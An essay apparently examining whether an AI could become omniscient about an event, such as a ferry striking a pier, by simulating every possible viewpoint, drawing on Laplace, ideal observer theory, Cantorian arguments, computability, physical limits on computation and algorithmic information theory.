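# Simulating Every Perspective: Whether an AI Could Become Omniscient This Way, and Whether Omniscience Could Ground Its Decisions

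## The argument and its premises

According to an old idea, a mind that could take up every viewpoint on an event would know everything about it, and would therefore know what to do about it. Parts of this idea appear in theology, early mathematical physics and moral philosophy. In its modern form, the mind is an artificial intelligence that takes up each viewpoint by simulation, running a computation that reproduces what the observer experienced, or at least how the observer would respond.

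A viewpoint, or perspective, is what one observer registers, believes and feels about an event. Where the discussion needs a more exact definition, a viewpoint is a finite list of what reached the observer, in the order it arrived. Omniscience means knowing every true proposition and believing no false one.

No canonical text states the whole argument. Several writers have stated parts of it, mostly for other purposes. The chain below, which concerns one agent and one event, is a reconstruction from those parts.

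1. The agent can list all the viewpoints on the event.
2. It can run each viewpoint on the list.
3. It can tell which of these viewpoints are actual.
4. Running a viewpoint gives the agent what the viewpoint contains.
5. The agent can draw all the consequences of what it has learned.
6. It can include itself in what it simulates.

Therefore the agent is omniscient about the event.

7. Omniscience about an event fixes the right act.

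Therefore the agent knows what to do.

The first six premises are about knowledge and the seventh is about action. A person can accept either part without the other. They might think a machine could learn everything about an event and still have no reason to prefer one act to another, or that full knowledge would settle what is right but no machine will ever have it.

### A ferry strikes a pier

Suppose a ferry strikes a pier and three people see it. The captain turned the wheel, felt the bow come round too late, and believes the steering failed. A passenger at the rail saw the pier coming, felt afraid, and fell when the ferry hit. The harbour master watched from his office as the ferry slid sideways, and believes the captain misjudged the current. Either the captain or the harbour master is right about the cause. An AI must decide whether to suspend tomorrow's service. If the steering is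 faulty and the ferry sails, it may crash again with people on board. If the captain misjudged the current, suspending the service would strand everyone who depends on it without fixing the cause.

In the argument, the AI first lists the viewpoints of the captain, the passenger, the harbour master and anyone else relevant (premise 1). It then simulates them, reproducing the late bow, the fear and the sideways slide (premise 2). The captain could have had many viewpoints that evening, some in which the wheel went slack in his hands and some in which it felt normal, and the AI picks out the one he did have (premise 3). Having simulated it, the AI knows what the captain knew. On a strong reading, it also gains phenomenal knowledge, which is knowledge of what an experience is like for the one who has it, so it no longer knows the passenger's fear only by description (premise 4).

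Next the AI combines the records. The captain glanced at the bridge clock as he turned the wheel, and the harbour master noted the time of the impact, so the AI can work out the interval between the two, which neither man knew (premise 5). The AI is also part of the situation, since people will change their plans according to what it announces, and its own decision is one of the facts about tomorrow (premise 6). From all this, it knows whether to suspend the service (premise 7).

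### The partial versions

The best-known description of an all-knowing mind comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities* (1814), which grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. Laplace started from the principle that nothing occurs without a cause, so the present state of the universe is the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state after it. He then imagined an intelligence that could grasp at one instant all the forces in nature and the situation of every being, and that was vast enough to analyze these data. A single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and of the lightest atom. For such an intelligence, "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present".

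Laplace made no exception for human choices, since he held that even the freest will needs a motive to determine it. He took astronomy as his model. Edmond Halley had recognised the comet of 1682 as the one seen in 1531 and 1607, and had announced its next return. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path. Laplace thought that the path of a single molecule of air is as regular as a planet's orbit, and that the only difference comes from our ignorance.

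Laplace added that human beings will always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he described, so they need probability, which it does not. He defined the probability of an event as the number of cases favourable to it divided by the number of all equally possible cases, where "equally possible" means that we are equally undecided about them. A bystander on the quay who knows only that the cause was the steering or the current, and has no reason to favour either, gives each a probability of 1/2.

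Laplace's picture is a model for much of premises 3 and 5, but it contains no viewpoints. Laplace began with forces and positions, so observers enter only as some of the bodies. He did not place the intelligence inside the universe it calculates, which would raise the issue in premise 6, and he gave it no decisions to make. Heninger and Johnson apply the picture to AI in *superintelligence is not omniscience* (2023). They describe the argument that if the world is as predictable as Laplace suggests, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to exploit that regularity and excel in any domain. They then dispute it using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

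Premises 1 and 2 have a closer precedent in computer science. The online essay *Dreams of AIXI*, named after a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, describes how one could use infinite or nearly infinite computing power to make a weighted search through the programs that correctly predict all the observations collected so far.

Moral philosophers supplied the last premise. In 1952 Roderick Firth described an ideal observer, an impartial judge who is omniscient about all non-ethical facts and whose reactions determine what is right. Kawall, in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006), calls this perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the view. He also notes that such theories commonly require full information about the case in hand, and that many require omniscience. R.M. Hare introduced his archangel in 1981. In a passage quoted on the Oxford web page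 *R.M. Hare*, the archangel scans all the properties of a new situation at once, including the consequences of each alternative, and frames a principle that he could accept whatever role he had in the situation.

David Pearce's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012) comes nearest to joining the two parts of the argument. It describes a "full-spectrum superintelligence" that would understand every possible first-person perspective and would care about other beings because it understood them. But Pearce expected such minds to descend from genetically enhanced humans and doubted that a digital computer could ever become one.

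### Omniscience and logical omniscience

The standard definitions of omniscience come from the philosophy of religion, where the question is what God knows. The simplest one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* is that a being S is omniscient if and only if, for every proposition p, if p is true then S knows p. Alvin Plantinga and others add that S believes nothing false. This makes no difference if nobody can believe the denial of something they know. But it is relevant to a simulator, which takes in other people's beliefs along with their observations. The captain and the harbour master disagree about the cause, so one of them is wrong. An AI that adopted both beliefs as its own would believe something false, even if it also held many true beliefs.

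Logical omniscience is a different property, which an agent has if it knows every proposition q that follows logically from propositions p₁, …, pₙ that it knows. A being that knows every truth has this property, because whatever follows from truths is true. But a logically omniscient agent need not know every truth. It could know everything that follows from the ferry timetable without knowing that there was a collision.

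Premise 5 amounts to the claim that the simulating agent is logically omniscient, at least about the event. Theologians have disagreed about whether perfect knowledge involves inference. Thomas Aquinas held that God does not deduce conclusions from premises, while George Mavrodes conjectured in 1988 that all of God's knowledge is inferential. The simulating AI is closer to Mavrodes's God, because after running two viewpoints it has two records and must still infer whatever follows only from both together.

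Some truths hold from one viewpoint and fail from another. "I am at the wheel" is true for the captain at the moment of impact and false for the passenger. Edward Wierenga proposed in 2002 a definition that allows for this. Write ⟨x, t⟩ for the perspective of person x at time t. A being S is omniscient if it meets two conditions for every proposition p and every perspective ⟨x, t⟩:

- if p is true at ⟨x, t⟩, then S knows that p is true at ⟨x, t⟩;
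- if S is itself at ⟨x, t⟩ and p is true there, then S knows p at ⟨x, t⟩.

By this standard, the AI needs to know that "I am at the wheel" is true for the captain, but it does not need to think this about itself.

Linda Zagzebski set a higher standard in 2008 with what she called omnisubjectivity, a perfectly accurate and complete grasp of every conscious being's first-person perspective. She compared it to perfected empathy and argued that an omniscient God must have it. The simulation argument needs the converse claim, that a being with such a grasp of every perspective must be omniscient.

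The conclusion of the first six premises is also more modest than omniscience in the theological sense, because it covers only the truths about one event. The argument therefore avoids a puzzle about knowing all truths. Patrick Grim argued in 1988 that there is no set of all truths. Suppose there were such a set, T, and let t be any truth. For each subset of T there is a distinct truth, either that t belongs to that subset or that it does not. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of T. But by Cantor's theorem, any set has more subsets than members, so T cannot contain all the truths. The truths used in this proof, about which sets contain t, do not seem to be truths about a ferry. Plantinga replied to Grim that a being could know all truths without there being a set of them. He pointed out that a parallel argument shows that there is no set of all propositions, yet we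 understand the statement that every proposition is either true or false.

Limiting the conclusion to one event raises the problem of where the event stops. Last year's repair to the steering gear surely counts as part of it. The event must also extend into the future, because the AI's decision concerns tomorrow, and philosophers dispute whether omniscience includes knowledge of the future. Peter Geach held that there is no future to know apart from present trends and tendencies.

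### Which viewpoints "all" covers

The word "all" in premise 1 can mean all actual viewpoints, which are those that some real observer has, or all possible viewpoints, which are those that some observer could have. Every actual viewpoint is also a possible one, but the argument changes a good deal depending on which set is meant.

If "all" covers only the actual viewpoints, the list is short: the captain, the passenger, the harbour master, and anyone else who was watching. This makes premise 3 trivial, because the list contains only actual viewpoints, but premise 1 becomes demanding. The AI can write the list only if it already knows who was there and what information reached them, and computing power alone does not provide that knowledge.

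The step from the actual viewpoints to omniscience also depends on the assumption that every truth about the event either appears in some actual viewpoint or follows from the actual viewpoints taken together. Suppose that a pin in the steering gear, in a compartment nobody entered, either sheared or held, and that the three witnesses would have had the same experiences either way. The AI could not tell from their viewpoints which had happened, however faithfully it simulated them.

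Including possible viewpoints closes the gap, at least for anything that an observer could have seen. The list now contains the viewpoint of an engineer crouching in the compartment with a torch who saw the pin shear, and that of an engineer who saw the same pin hold. Premise 1 no longer requires any information about that evening, because the list contains every record that any observer could have had. For the same reason, the list is identical whether the steering failed or the captain misjudged the current. The AI therefore cannot learn the cause from the list as a whole and has to learn it at premise 3, by finding out which entries are actual. The argument now depends mostly on that premise.

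A set in between would contain the viewpoints that observers could have had on the event as it actually happened. If the pin sheared, this set includes the engineer who saw it shear and excludes the one who saw it hold. Simulating this set would give an AI what it needs to identify the cause, but the AI can't separate these viewpoints from the other possible ones unless it already knows what happened to the pin.

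The decision adds viewpoints that nobody has yet. If the service runs, there will be passengers on tomorrow's crossing, and if the AI suspends it, people will be waiting on the quay. Which of these viewpoints become actual depends on the AI's choice, so a list of tonight's actual viewpoints contains none of them.

The writers whose ideas the argument combines had different sets of perspectives in mind. Zagzebski's omnisubjectivity covers every conscious being that exists. Hare's archangel imagines himself in each role within one situation. Pearce's set is the broadest and includes possible minds in other galaxies and in other branches of the quantum wavefunction. Laplace needed no such set, because the intelligence he imagined already knew the actual state of the universe, and so had the answer that premise 3 leaves the AI to find.

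## Listing and running every possible viewpoint

If "all viewpoints" means all possible viewpoints, the AI can list them without knowing anything about the evening of the collision. Whether it can finish the list and then run every viewpoint on it depends on how we model a viewpoint. The simplest model is a finite record of yes/no observations. A viewpoint could also be a process that a computer carries out, or an endless stream of observations.

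### Finite records

Suppose the AI describes what an observer took in by answering twenty yes/no questions in a fixed order, such as whether the wheel felt slack, whether the bow came round late, and whether the ferry slid sideways before it hit. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, each viewpoint becomes a string of twenty digits. Every added question doubles the number of strings, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them. The AI can list them all by counting in binary from twenty zeros to twenty ones. It can prove that it has left none out, because every such string is a binary number in that range.

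Observations with more than two outcomes only need more binary digits. A clock reading to the nearest minute takes eleven, since a day has 1,440 minutes and 2¹¹ is 2,048. The AI doesn't have to fix the length of the records in advance. It can list the two records of length one, then the four of length two, then the eight of length three, and so on. The list never ends, but the AI reaches every finite record after a finite number of steps.

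A computer can easily handle a million short records, so premise 1 is easy to satisfy for an event this small. Most of the entries would be useless because they combine observations that no real collision could produce together. Removing them requires knowledge of ferries and people, which the AI has to get from somewhere other than the list.

### Computable processes

A record contains what reached the observer but not the process that produced it, so the AI needs a program to run a viewpoint. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) uses two programs. One generates a universe as an endless string of digits, and the other extracts from that string what a single observer perceives. The paper uses a video camera as the observer to avoid disputes about how to model people. The second program has to contain the camera's location, orientation and powers of perception, and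 it outputs a record of everything the camera has registered so far.

Programs are themselves finite strings, so the AI can list all such pairs in the same way as it lists records. Running them is harder, because some programs never stop. An AI that ran them one after another would get stuck at the first endless one. The standard remedy is dovetailing, which means running all the programs by turns:

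- at stage 1, run program 1 for one step;
- at stage 2, run programs 1 and 2 for one further step each;
- at stage k, run programs 1 to k for one further step each.

Program n takes its m-th step at stage n + m − 1, so no program waits forever. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) describes a version that also varies the input to each program, and compares it to the zigzag path Georg Cantor used to list all pairs of whole numbers. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* applies the technique to whole universes. In its version, the first program gets every second step, the second program gets every second remaining step, and so on, so every moment of every computable universe is eventually computed. The inhabitants would not notice the gaps between steps, because they experience only the time inside their own universe.

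So if some program reproduces the captain's viewpoint, an AI with unlimited time would run it by dovetailing, for as many steps as anyone liked. But it would not know which program that was. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that it could not even sort the programs that halt from those that run forever. Suppose a procedure H could take any program and any input and report correctly whether the program halts on that input. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if p halts, and halts if p doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. Dovetailing will eventually reveal every program that halts, but if a program is still running after a billion stages, the AI often has no way to tell whether it will ever halt.

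The same difficulty affects the search for a viewpoint. For any program p, one can build a new program that runs p without printing anything and then, if p halts, prints the captain's record. The new program prints the record if and only if p halts, so a procedure that could tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the record would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem (1953) generalises this to every property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that interact with an environment. An agent can be treated as an ordinary program whose inputs are the description of the environment and the random events, and whose output is the history of the interaction, so no procedure can decide every question about its behaviour.

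*Life, The Mind, and Everything* (2016) goes further and concludes that no formal theory of material consciousness can decide whether programs are conscious. That seems too strong. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes, and two programs can compute the same thing in different ways. If a theory held that a program is conscious whenever its code contains a certain kind of subroutine, one could check by reading the code. The theorem applies to theories that tie consciousness to outward behaviour, which many theories don't do.

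*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but does not rule out a verdict on any particular one. An AI that deliberately built a simulation of the captain would know what it had built. However, it would need information about the captain to build it, and running everything was appealing because the AI would not need any.

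### Endless streams

An observer who lived forever would produce an endless record, and so would an instrument that measured the angle of the bow to more and more decimal places. Even an infinite list could not contain every possible record of this kind.

Cantor's diagonal argument proves this. Suppose somebody offers a list s₁, s₂, s₃, … of endless streams of 0s and 1s. Write sₙ(n) for the n-th digit of the n-th stream, and define a new stream d by d(n) = 1 − sₙ(n). In other words, go down the diagonal of the table and change every digit:

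| | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| s₂ | 1 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| s₃ | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 |
| s₄ | 1 | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The stream d differs from s₁ in the first digit, from s₂ in the second, and from sₙ in the n-th, so it is nowhere on the list. Adding d at the top doesn't help, because the same construction applied to the longer list gives another missing stream.

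The proof doesn't depend on limits of time or memory, so a faster computer makes no difference. The AI's list of finite records includes every finite beginning of d, and the AI could follow d indefinitely. But it cannot have a list that contains every endless stream in full.

This is consistent with dovetailing, which runs every program, including all those that print endless streams. There are only as many programs as there are whole numbers, so most streams have no program that prints them. Even the streams that do have programs cannot all appear on a list that a computer produces, if the list contains only complete streams. If they could, a program could print d by changing the n-th digit of the n-th stream for each n, so d would have to be on the list even though it differs from every stream there. Dovetailing avoids this contradiction because some of the programs it runs print a few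 digits and then run forever without printing any more. A machine that tried to compute d from them would end up waiting for a digit that never came, and there is no general way to detect when this has happened.

Finite records seem enough for three witnesses to a ferry accident, since human lives are finite and human senses have limited precision. The AI would need infinite records only if "every possible viewpoint" included immortal observers or perfectly exact measurements.

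### The physical cost

A finite list can still be too long. In Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much computing all the matter in the universe could have done since the big bang. He began with the Margolus–Levitin theorem, by which a physical system can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second. Here E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible state and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. The matter close enough for us to have received information from it fills a volume of roughly (ct)³, where c is the speed of light and t the age of the universe. If its density is ρ, its energy is about ρc² × (ct)³. Dividing by ħ and multiplying by the time available gives

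number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

For a density of about 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre and an age of about 10¹⁰ years, the total is about 10¹²⁰ operations. Lloyd calculated from the maximum possible entropy of the same matter that it could hold about 10⁹⁰ bits. The figure rises to 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too, though he warned that this part of the estimate has to wait for a full quantum theory of gravity.

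With n yes/no observations, there are 2ⁿ records. Suppose the AI spends only one operation on each record, which is not even enough to write it down. Since 2³⁹⁸ is about 6 × 10¹¹⁹ and 2³⁹⁹ is about 1.3 × 10¹²⁰, all the computation in the universe's history would be enough for only about 398 observations. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots contains 400. If the AI also kept the records, the memory available in matter alone would run out at 291 observations.

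Waiting longer would gain little. Under Lloyd's formula, the total number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times as old could have performed a hundred times as many, enough for about seven more observations. Quantum computers are also subject to this limit, because Lloyd derived it from quantum mechanics. A quantum computer can put 400 bits into a combination of all 2⁴⁰⁰ values, but measuring the bits gives only one.

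Dovetailing is subject to the same limit. The first K stages take 1 + 2 + … + K, or about K²/2, steps, so 10¹²⁰ operations would allow about 1.4 × 10⁶⁰ stages. If the AI runs the programs in order of length, it would reach only those of up to about 200 bits, the equivalent of 25 typed characters. A program for the captain is surely longer than that. The 400th program would not even get its first step under the schedule that gives every second step to the first program.

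*Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a better schedule called FAST, which computes all computable objects side by side and produces each one as quickly as the fastest program for that object would, up to a constant factor. This factor doesn't depend on how long the program runs, but it roughly doubles with every bit of the program's length. For a 400-bit program it is about 2⁴⁰⁰, which is again more than the number of operations the universe could have performed so far.

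The actual human past is far smaller. Suppose that 10¹¹ people have lived for an average of 50 years each, and that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to reproduce a brain's activity. The last figure is a guess and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more in either direction. Fifty years are about 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds, so all these lives would take about 1.6 × 10³⁵ operations. That is well within physical limits, since by the Margolus–Levitin formula one kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second if all its energy went into computing.

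Present technology is much further away. A very large training run, the computation that produces an AI model, takes roughly 10²⁷ operations. Simulating the human past would take about 160 million times as many. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, estimates that the largest training runs have grown by about a factor of 4 per year over the last decade. If that growth continued, training runs would reach the required size in 13 or 14 years, though nothing guarantees that it will.

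These sums cover only the running of the lives. The AI would also need to know what each person was like and what happened to them, and most of that information is lost. If it ran every alternative instead, the number of operations needed would again grow enormously. With all 10¹²⁰ operations, it could rerun the human past for every combination of only 281 unknown yes/no details.

### Worst cases and good approximations

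In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson illustrates this kind of gap with the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He treats such gaps as differences in kind because they are so large. His main distinction is between problems where the work grows like a fixed power of the size n, such as n², and problems where it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. One of his examples is searching for a mathematical proof of up to 1,000 symbols by trying every string of 1,000 binary digits. The universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer had checked them all.

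But there may be a way to find a proof without trying every string. Aaronson recounts that Kurt Gödel raised this possibility in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. The question is now known as the P versus NP problem, which asks whether a computer can quickly find solutions to every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most experts believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

Writing out all 2ⁿ records would take the simulating AI at least 2ⁿ steps, whatever method it used. But if it only needs to find one record that passes some quick test, such as agreeing with the damage to the pier, there may be a shortcut that skips almost all of the list.

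Genewein and colleagues take a similar view of artificial superintelligence, by which they mean a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. They hold that it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. They say it would still face physical limits, such as the speed of light, the energy that computation requires, and the real time that experiments on weather or societies take unless a simulation is precise enough to replace them. It would also be limited by ignorance and the finite precision of measurements, by what is practical to compute, and by logic, including the halting problem.

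They add that the limits of practical computation often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computing power than the worst case would require. One of their examples is chess, where brute-force search fails and programs have improved by searching more selectively, with rules of thumb and learned estimates of how good a position is. The authors therefore think that one cannot easily tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve some particular thing, and they leave open, among other questions, whether it could simulate a full human brain.

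This is a fair reply to anyone who infers from 2⁴⁰⁰ that an AI could never understand a complicated event. It gives much less support to premises 1 and 2, which are about all the viewpoints. A random sample of 10,000 records will usually show what share of the possible records have some feature to within one percentage point, whether the full list has 2²⁰ entries or 2⁴⁰⁰. But if the fact that matters appears only in the record of an engineer who looked at one particular pin, the sample will almost certainly miss it. To find that record, the AI has to know where to look, so it is no longer relying on having checked every viewpoint.

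### Whether there is a set of everything to know

Even with unlimited time and memory, the AI would have to know when its list of viewpoints was complete. For twenty yes/no questions, it can prove that it has listed every combination of answers. It is less clear what a complete list would be for everything there is to know.

Grim's argument that there is no set of all truths is a problem for any list of every possible viewpoint. In *Logic and Limits of Knowledge and Truth*, he sought to work out what Cantor's and Gödel's results imply about whether omniscience is possible. Plantinga denied that knowing every truth requires a set of all truths, and the two published their letters debating this as *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments* (1993).

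Grim's first answer was that logicians use sets to explain the word "every". To interpret "every proposition is true or false", they specify a set of things that "every" ranges over. If there is no set of all propositions, the sentence has no interpretation of the usual kind. On the usual explanation, "everything is F" is true when every member of the set is F. Plantinga objected that this explanation already uses the word "every", so it cannot be what gives the word its meaning.

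Grim then produced a version of his argument without sets. Let T be any property that supposedly belongs to all truths and nothing else, and call the things that have it t's. Suppose we could pair the t's one-to-one with the properties that apply to at least one t, together with one property that applies to nothing, so that no property was left over. Write g(t) for the property paired with t, and let D be the property of being a t to which g(t) does not apply. If D were paired with some t, it would apply to that t if and only if it did not, which is impossible. So D has no partner, and there are more of these properties than t's. But for each property there is a separate truth, for instance the truth that it is a property. Hence there are more truths than t's, and T does not belong to all truths. This is the diagonal argument again, with truths in place of rows and properties in place of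 streams.

Plantinga replied that there is no such property as D. He argued that when several premises lead to a contradiction, we should give up the one with the least intuitive support, and he was far more confident that every proposition is either true or not true than that D exists. Grim objected that even if D isn't a property, it is still a condition that somebody has specified, and there is a truth about each condition, so one can run the argument again with conditions in place of properties.

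The objection that troubled Grim most was that his own conclusion, "No proposition is about all propositions," is itself about all propositions, so if it is true, it does not exist. Plantinga added that any argument for it would need at least one premise about all propositions, so the argument could be sound only if one of its premises did not exist. Grim called this reasoning beautiful and deep, and gave up asserting a general conclusion. Instead, he would wait for someone to propose a particular set of truths or omniscient being, then show what that candidate left out. Plantinga answered that even these particular arguments have premises that could not exist unless some propositions were about all propositions. The exchange ended without agreement.

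Later writers have mostly disagreed with Grim. Lembke (2012) considers Plantinga's critique decisive and the original argument self-refuting. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that "truth" and "proposition" are not terms that sort things into individuals, so the lack of a set of truths does not rule out omniscience. Plantinga's self-reference objection seems strong against the general claim that nobody could know everything, but weaker against Grim's case-by-case method, where the question is whether one can reject each new diagonal property without an arbitrary choice.

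The argument also applies to viewpoints. Suppose there were a set of all possible viewpoints, and that for every group of viewpoints in the set, some possible observer has exactly that group in mind. Observers with different groups in mind have different viewpoints, so there would be at least as many viewpoints as groups. By Cantor's theorem, there are more groups than viewpoints, so the two suppositions can't both be true. An AI that works with finite records avoids the contradiction because the second supposition is then false. For example, twenty yes/no questions give 2²⁰ possible records but 2 to the power of 2²⁰ groups of records, so records of that length could describe only a tiny fraction of the groups.

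### Whether an agent can know that it knows everything

A theorem in Rathke (2026), in *Knowing that you do not know everything*, concerns the agent's knowledge of its own completeness. Let Ω be the set of all states the world could be in. For the ferry, let there be only two: state a, in which the pin sheared, and state b, in which it held. An event is a set of states, and KE is the set of states in which the agent knows that the event E has occurred. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬KE contains the states in which she does not know it. Rathke makes two assumptions about knowledge:

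- Truth: KE ⊆ E, so the agent knows only what is the case;
- Monotonicity: if E ⊆ F, then KE ⊆ KF, so if one event implies another and the agent knows the first, she knows the second.

The theorem is that K¬KΩ = ∅. There is no state in which the agent knows ¬KΩ. The proof takes two lines:

1. By Truth, K¬KΩ ⊆ ¬KΩ.
2. Since ¬KΩ ⊆ Ω, Monotonicity gives K¬KΩ ⊆ KΩ.

No state belongs both to KΩ and to its complement, so K¬KΩ is empty.

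Rathke interprets ¬KΩ as the event that the agent lacks some knowledge. On that reading, the agent can never know that she lacks something. Rathke also concludes that the agent cannot know whether she knows everything, because reflecting on ¬KΩ gives her the same empty result whether or not anything is missing.

The mathematics is correct, but it does not support the larger conclusion. Rathke would also have to show that the agent can never know KΩ, but the two assumptions allow the agent to know it. For example, both assumptions hold for an agent who knows every event whenever it happens (KE = E for every event E). She knows everything in both states (KΩ = Ω), and she also knows KΩ in both states (KKΩ = Ω).

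We can also drop the assumption that KΩ = Ω, to which Rathke might object because the paper deliberately avoids it. Let KE = E ∩ {a}, so that the agent knows exactly what has happened if the pin sheared and knows nothing if it held. Truth and Monotonicity still hold, but KΩ is now only {a}. In state a, she knows every event that has occurred. The event that she knows everything is {a}, and K{a} = {a}, so in that state she also knows that she knows everything.

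Reading ¬KΩ as a lack of some knowledge is also a problem. Ω is the event that some state or other obtains, which is trivially true, like the statement that the pin either sheared or held. Every event is a subset of Ω, so by Monotonicity an agent who knows anything also knows Ω. ¬KΩ therefore contains only states in which she knows nothing at all. The theorem establishes the unsurprising result that nobody can know that they know nothing, since knowing this would itself be knowledge.

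An agent can know about a specific gap in their knowledge. Suppose the harbour master cannot tell state a from state b, so that K{a} and K{b} are both empty, while KΩ = Ω. Then ¬K{a} = Ω and K¬K{a} = Ω. In both states, he knows that he doesn't know whether the pin sheared. Rathke's assumptions permit this ordinary kind of ignorance.

Rathke also considers an agent who learns something new. She can then know that her earlier knowledge was incomplete, but according to Rathke she still cannot know whether anything is left to learn. This conclusion relies on the same theorem, applied at the later time, so it faces the same counterexamples.

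Rathke's worry may still be right about real agents, for a reason outside the model. The model takes the set Ω as given, but the AI has to construct it from the questions it thought to ask. If none of its twenty questions concerns the pin, the AI can prove that its list contains all 1,048,576 records, but none of them will include the pin. A twenty-first question about the pin would double the list and fix the omission, but the AI would have to think of the pin first. When it has to decide about tomorrow's ferry, it will again have to act without having thought of everything.

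## Telling which viewpoints are actual and what will follow

The list of all 1,048,576 records of twenty yes/no answers is the same whether the steering failed or the captain misjudged the current. Algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, can be used to calculate how little information the list contains and how much the AI must add to pick out the captain's actual record.

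### How much information a complete list contains

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string s, written K(s), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s on some fixed universal computer. A string of a billion zeros has a low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A string of a billion random bits has a complexity of about a billion bits, because usually no program much shorter than the string can print it.

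A program that prints every record of length n needs only fixed instructions for counting in binary and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. Writing n takes 5 bits when n is 20 and 20 bits when n is 1,000,000, even though the list then has 2^1,000,000 entries.

It takes much more information to specify one record on the list. Only 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs have fewer than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in a thousand of the 2ⁿ records has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself, and a typical record takes about n bits to specify. An AI that has run every viewpoint still has to specify which one the captain had, and that usually takes about as many bits as the record contains.

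In *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), the physicist Max Tegmark applied this reasoning to the whole universe. He imagined an experimenter called Angélica who measures n silver atoms, each of which can come out "up" or "down". In versions of quantum mechanics where the wavefunction never collapses, the final state contains all 2ⁿ sequences of results, each with an Angélica who has just written it down. This final state is no harder to describe than the state before the experiment, but describing what any one Angélica wrote takes n bits. Tegmark suggested that the positions of stars and planets are like her results, because chaotic processes amplified microscopic quantum differences. The universe as a whole could therefore have a very short description and still look enormously complicated to everyone in it.

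Tegmark's claim about the universe depends on the assumptions that the wavefunction never collapses and that the universe began in a simple state. He acknowledged that if each measurement really selects one result, it adds one bit to the description of the universe. The calculation about lists and their members doesn't depend on either assumption.

In *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković compared Tegmark's universe to the Library of Babel in Jorge Luis Borges's story, which holds every possible book of a certain length. One sentence can describe the whole library, but describing a particular book in it takes a very long text. Ćirković argued that only the information an observer can find within one branch of the wavefunction matters in physics. The AI likewise has to decide about a ferry in one branch, and a short description of all the branches doesn't help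 it.

However, the captain's record is not a random draw from the list. If the AI's knowledge of ferries narrowed the million records to about a thousand plausible ones, it would need ten more bits instead of twenty, but it would still have to get them from evidence about that evening.

### Weighting the programs

If the AI can't rule a record out, it can still treat it as less probable than others. To do so it needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities an agent gives to possibilities before it sees the evidence. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable possibility at once. Each program p gets the weight 2^(−length of p), which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. The prior probability of a record x is

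M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

A program ten bits longer than another therefore counts for about a thousandth as much. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a closely related definition that also covers hypotheses involving chance. It lists the hypotheses in a fixed order and gives the i-th a weight of 2^(−K(i)).

The AI then learns by Bayes' rule, under which the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Each program either prints the observed record or doesn't, so the AI discards those that don't and keeps the relative weights of the rest. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is the record x followed by a 1.

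This method guarantees a limit on the AI's prediction errors. Suppose a program of length ℓ generates everything the AI observes. The AI never discards that program, so M(x) never drops below 2^(−ℓ), however long the record becomes. Each time the AI gives the digit that actually comes next a probability below 1/2, M(x) falls by more than half, so this must happen fewer than ℓ times in total. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a version for worlds that involve chance, in which the AI's predictions eventually agree with those of any computable probability distribution that produces the data.

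This is the best support for premise 3, but the AI gains nothing by running everything. A program that runs all programs by dovetailing is very short, but its output is not the captain's record. To make it print that record, someone would have to add the record's location in the output, which uses up the bits that the short program saved. The length ℓ always includes the bits needed to specify the observer.

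The guarantee is also of little use for a single collision. If ℓ is 10,000 and the AI has seen only twenty digits, it could have predicted every one of them wrongly. An AI that treated everything it had ever observed as one long record would do better, because it would have made most of its mistakes before it heard about the ferry.

Program length also depends on the computer. If a c-bit translator lets machine A run machine B's programs, then those programs are at most c bits longer on A, and A gives them at least 2^(−c) times the weight that B does. This constant matters less as data accumulate, but with twenty observations it could determine the answer. For example, someone could design a universal machine on which the shortest programs all describe steering faults.

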